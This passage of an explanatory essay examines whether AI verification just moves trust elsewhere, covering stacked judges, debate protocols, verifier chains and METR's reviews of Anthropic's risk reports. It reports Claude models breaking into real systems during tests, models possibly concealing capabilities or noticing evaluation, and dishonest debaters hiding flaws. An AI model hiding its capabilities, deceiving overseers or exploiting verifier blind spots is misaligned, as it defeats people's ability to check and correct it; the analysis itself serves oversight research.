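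A measurement also stops being valid when the cases change, such as when customers learn which requests get past the judge. A verifier may also not be working at all. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier in its assessment of chemical and biological risks. A shop can guard against this by regularly inserting a few known faults and confirming that the verifier flags them.

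### What a second imperfect check adds

Each passed check changes the odds that a run is sound:

odds after = odds before × (chance that a sound run passes / chance that a faulty run passes).

Suppose 5% of runs are faulty, so the odds are 19 to 1 that a run is sound. Two judges each pass 95% of sound runs and 10% of faulty ones. The second judge adds less assurance the more it passes the same faulty runs as the first.

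| Checks passed | Odds that the run is sound | Faulty runs among those passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 to 1 | 5% |
| First judge | 181 to 1 | 0.55% |
| Both, with independent errors | 1,715 to 1 | 0.06% |
| Both, if the second repeats half of the first's misses | 343 to 1 | 0.29% |
| Both, if the second copies the first's verdicts | 181 to 1 | 0.55% |

A second judge that misses half of the errors the first judge missed still almost halves the share of faulty runs that get through. It would have to miss nearly all of them to be useless. The weakness of this reply is that developers rarely know how much two verifiers' errors overlap, and they may underestimate the overlap.

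An internal check can miss problems that come to light during preparation for an external one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic used an AI agent to search for transcripts of such tests, scanned about 141,000 of them, and found three incidents. The search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Staff found these in August while assembling material for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

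Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is reassuring, but with only four known cases to test against, the scan's catch rate could be as low as 47% (at 95% confidence). Claude was also reviewing the work of Claude models, so it may have missed the same things they did.

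### Chains that end in a proof checker

Of the available verifiers, a proof checker can most safely be trusted without another verifier to check it. Its core can be small enough for people to read in full, and several teams can write checkers independently and compare their results on the same proofs. The checker can also be simpler than the system that found the proof, so it can determine whether a proof is valid even if none of its users could have produced it.

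Critics can accept all this and still object that the specification may not capture what people intended. But the specification may then be the only thing left to doubt, and it may be as short as the kettle shop's one-line rule for approving refunds.

### How a weaker judge could decide a debate

The hardest case for layered checking is a model whose work nobody can assess in full. One proposal, which Irving and colleagues made in 2018, is to have two models debate the work in front of a less capable judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from programming:

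1. One model submits a large set of code changes.
2. Its opponent claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a particular input.
3. The first model traces the function step by step and cites the documentation of a software library that it uses.
4. The opponent replies that the live system runs a different version of the library.
5. A person looks up the version.

The person settles the dispute by judging only one narrow claim, without reading the code. The method relies on the opponent to find the weak point.

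The original theory assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) removed this assumption for the honest side. If solving a problem takes T steps, the honest debater can win with roughly T log T steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. For a million steps, that is about 20 times the original work, ignoring constant factors. The number of human judgements stays fixed, however large T becomes. In the paper's example of a model that drafts legal contracts, a person would read the same small number of sentences whether the contract had ten pages or a thousand.

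This is the strongest theoretical reply to the relocation claim, because it moves trust from a very long piece of work to a few short questions. It requires that the debaters be able to write out an argument that people could check in full, given enough time, and that real people answer the final questions. The debaters may predict what people would say, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues insist on actual human judgements for assurance.

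The theory also defines the correct answer as the one that human judgement supports. It allows for random variation in people's answers, but a mistake that nearly everyone makes counts as correct.

Practical evidence is more limited. Earlier experiments show "some positive signs" that debate leads to more accurate judgements, according to the 2025 paper. In some of these experiments, debaters read a long article and had to persuade a judge using short quotations. That judge lacked information, whereas a person overseeing a very capable model may have all the information and still not understand it.

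### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate works only if the honest side can locate the flaw in the dishonest side's argument. Barnes and Christiano tested debates with human debaters and judges. In *Debate update* (2020), they reported that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate, and they had no fix for this problem.

For example, suppose a number with hundreds of digits is the product of two large primes. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and asserts for each range that it contains no factor. Both debaters can quickly learn from a standard test that the number is not prime, so both know that at least one assertion is false. But to say which one, the honest debater would have to find a factor, and no known method can do this in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.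 Whichever range is chosen for further debate, the dishonest debater can divide it again and make the same assertion about each part.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2025 proposal changes what the honest side has to do:

1. A *prover* states an answer and splits the argument for it into smaller claims.
2. An *estimator* gives a probability that each claim is true, without having to name a false one.
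3. The prover picks a claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.
4. The two repeat the process with that claim.
5. In the last round, a person's judgement replaces the estimate.

The prover scores points for showing that the estimator's probabilities are wrong or inconsistent. Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover does this again, the next estimate is off by about 1 point. The prover therefore gains very little by hiding the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, on average, an estimator can counter a dishonest prover using not much more computation than the prover uses.

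This protection requires honest provers to make *stable* arguments, because an estimator can defeat a sound argument by casting a little doubt on many of its parts. In a stable argument, if each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing, where ρ is a modest number. For example, if 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works, 10 of the 40 would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. If errors fall on the 40 at random, each would need a 25% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 1/0.25, or 4.

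An agent's run is often much less stable than this. If the conclusion is that all 50 steps were correct, one wrong step overturns it, and ρ is 50. The method takes less work than checking the full argument only when ρ is much smaller than the number of claims, so it saves no work here. Each round can also handle only a few claims, because the work grows with q × 2³ᑫ for q claims. That factor is 128 for two claims and about 11 billion for ten.

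If no stable argument exists, the method rejects the prover even when the prover is right, because it can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. It therefore prevents the judge from accepting an argument that might contain a hidden flaw, but it doesn't find the flaw, and it can't establish some true conclusions.

An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues trace to their definition of stability. A proof checker accepts only theorems that follow from their definitions, and the 2024 paper's main result on uncertain human judgements is formalised in Lean. But a proof checker could not have shown which definition of stability best fits the arguments people care about.

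### Chains of increasingly capable verifiers

Another proposal is for a person to check a slightly more capable model, which then checks the next one, and so on up to a very capable model. Failures add up along this chain, as errors do over a long run. If ten independent checks each work 95% of the time, all ten will work only about 60% of the time.

Smaller steps should make each check easier, but they also require more checks. Halving the size of each step doubles the number of checks, so it helps only if it cuts the failure rate of each check by more than half, which nobody can assume. Capability may also jump from one model to the next, which would leave a gap that no intermediate model can fill.

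A failure early in the chain is especially damaging because if a person wrongly approves a model that hides its mistakes or intentions, every later approval depends on that model. A more capable verifier won't necessarily notice deception, just as a clever manager can believe a less clever employee's lie. Checking bank statements often protects the manager better than intelligence does. Each verifier in the chain would need similar access to evidence, and developers would have to plant faults and measure how many it catches.

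### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the company's own models, is an example of such a chain. It concludes that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, was low. According to the commentary on the report, the previous rating was "very low". The argument has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

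The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which is almost purely circular. Claude may well notice a gap in the reasoning, and that objection would be useful because people could check it. But its approval would be weak evidence, since a model that was hiding something would also have every reason to approve.

In October, METR published an outside review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

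That last doubt matters most, because a rating of "low" isn't evidence if the method would give it whether the risk was low or high. The argument from limited capabilities avoids this problem, since a model that can't cause a catastrophe is safe whatever its aims. Testers can also measure capabilities more directly than intentions, by setting hard tasks. But the argument depends on models not concealing what they can do, and Anthropic lists possible concealment among the report's limitations.

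The argument from capabilities also gets weaker as models improve. In October 2025, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was low, again partly because of its limited capabilities. When reviewing Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 the following March, METR (2026) mainly doubted whether the alignment tests were sensitive enough, since a model may notice that it is being tested. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, still rated the catastrophic risk from automated AI research as low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The review adds that Anthropic's best task-based tests for such research ability have saturated, meaning models score too high for the tests to measure further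 progress. Better evidence about safeguards would have to replace the argument from capabilities, and the review suggests that this evidence is not yet available.

Critics can then ask who checks METR. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not independent enough for the role, because some of its staff have close social ties to AI companies, it shares a workplace with some of the companies' employees, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants METR.

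Readers often can't judge the evidence for themselves. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) objects to relying on opaque judgement like this. There are no settled methods for measuring the risk that people will lose control of AI, so outsiders need to see the evidence to work out what a good assessment would look like.

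The claim that verification only moves the problem is therefore partly right here, because a reader who accepts the "low" rating on METR's word now has to trust METR. But METR's review also added information. METR had seen examples missing from the public version, and they led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review also identified which part of the argument mainly supported the rating, whereas a reader of Anthropic's report alone could have believed that the safeguards did.

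### Harmful and useful relocation

Moving trust from one thing to another is harmful when the second is no easier to check than the first and people rely on the result more because it now counts as verified. It is useful when the second is smaller, easier to check or better measured.

| Trust moves from | To | Is the new object easier to check? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's choice of payment method for each refund | One coded rule | Yes. People can read it once, and it covers every refund |
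| A judge's general impression of a refund | The delivery date in the courier's record | Yes, although the courier can make mistakes |
| A judge's individual verdicts | Its error rates on labelled runs | Yes, while new cases resemble the labelled ones |
| A long argument | One narrow question at the end of a debate | Yes, if the honest side can locate the flaw |
| A translation | A second model's opinion of it | No, unless tests show that the second model catches errors |
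| Claude's behaviour | Claude's approval of the evidence about it | No |
| Anthropic's risk rating | METR's judgement | In part, because METR has fewer reasons to favour the result but readers can't see all the evidence |

These advantages can conflict. A short rule is easy to read partly because it leaves things out, and a judge may be well measured only on faults that are easy to plant. The shop also has to consider how it will use the verdict. A second model's untested opinion of a translation does little harm if it only decides which paragraphs a translator reads first, but it can do a lot of harm if the shop dismisses the translator because every paragraph has passed.
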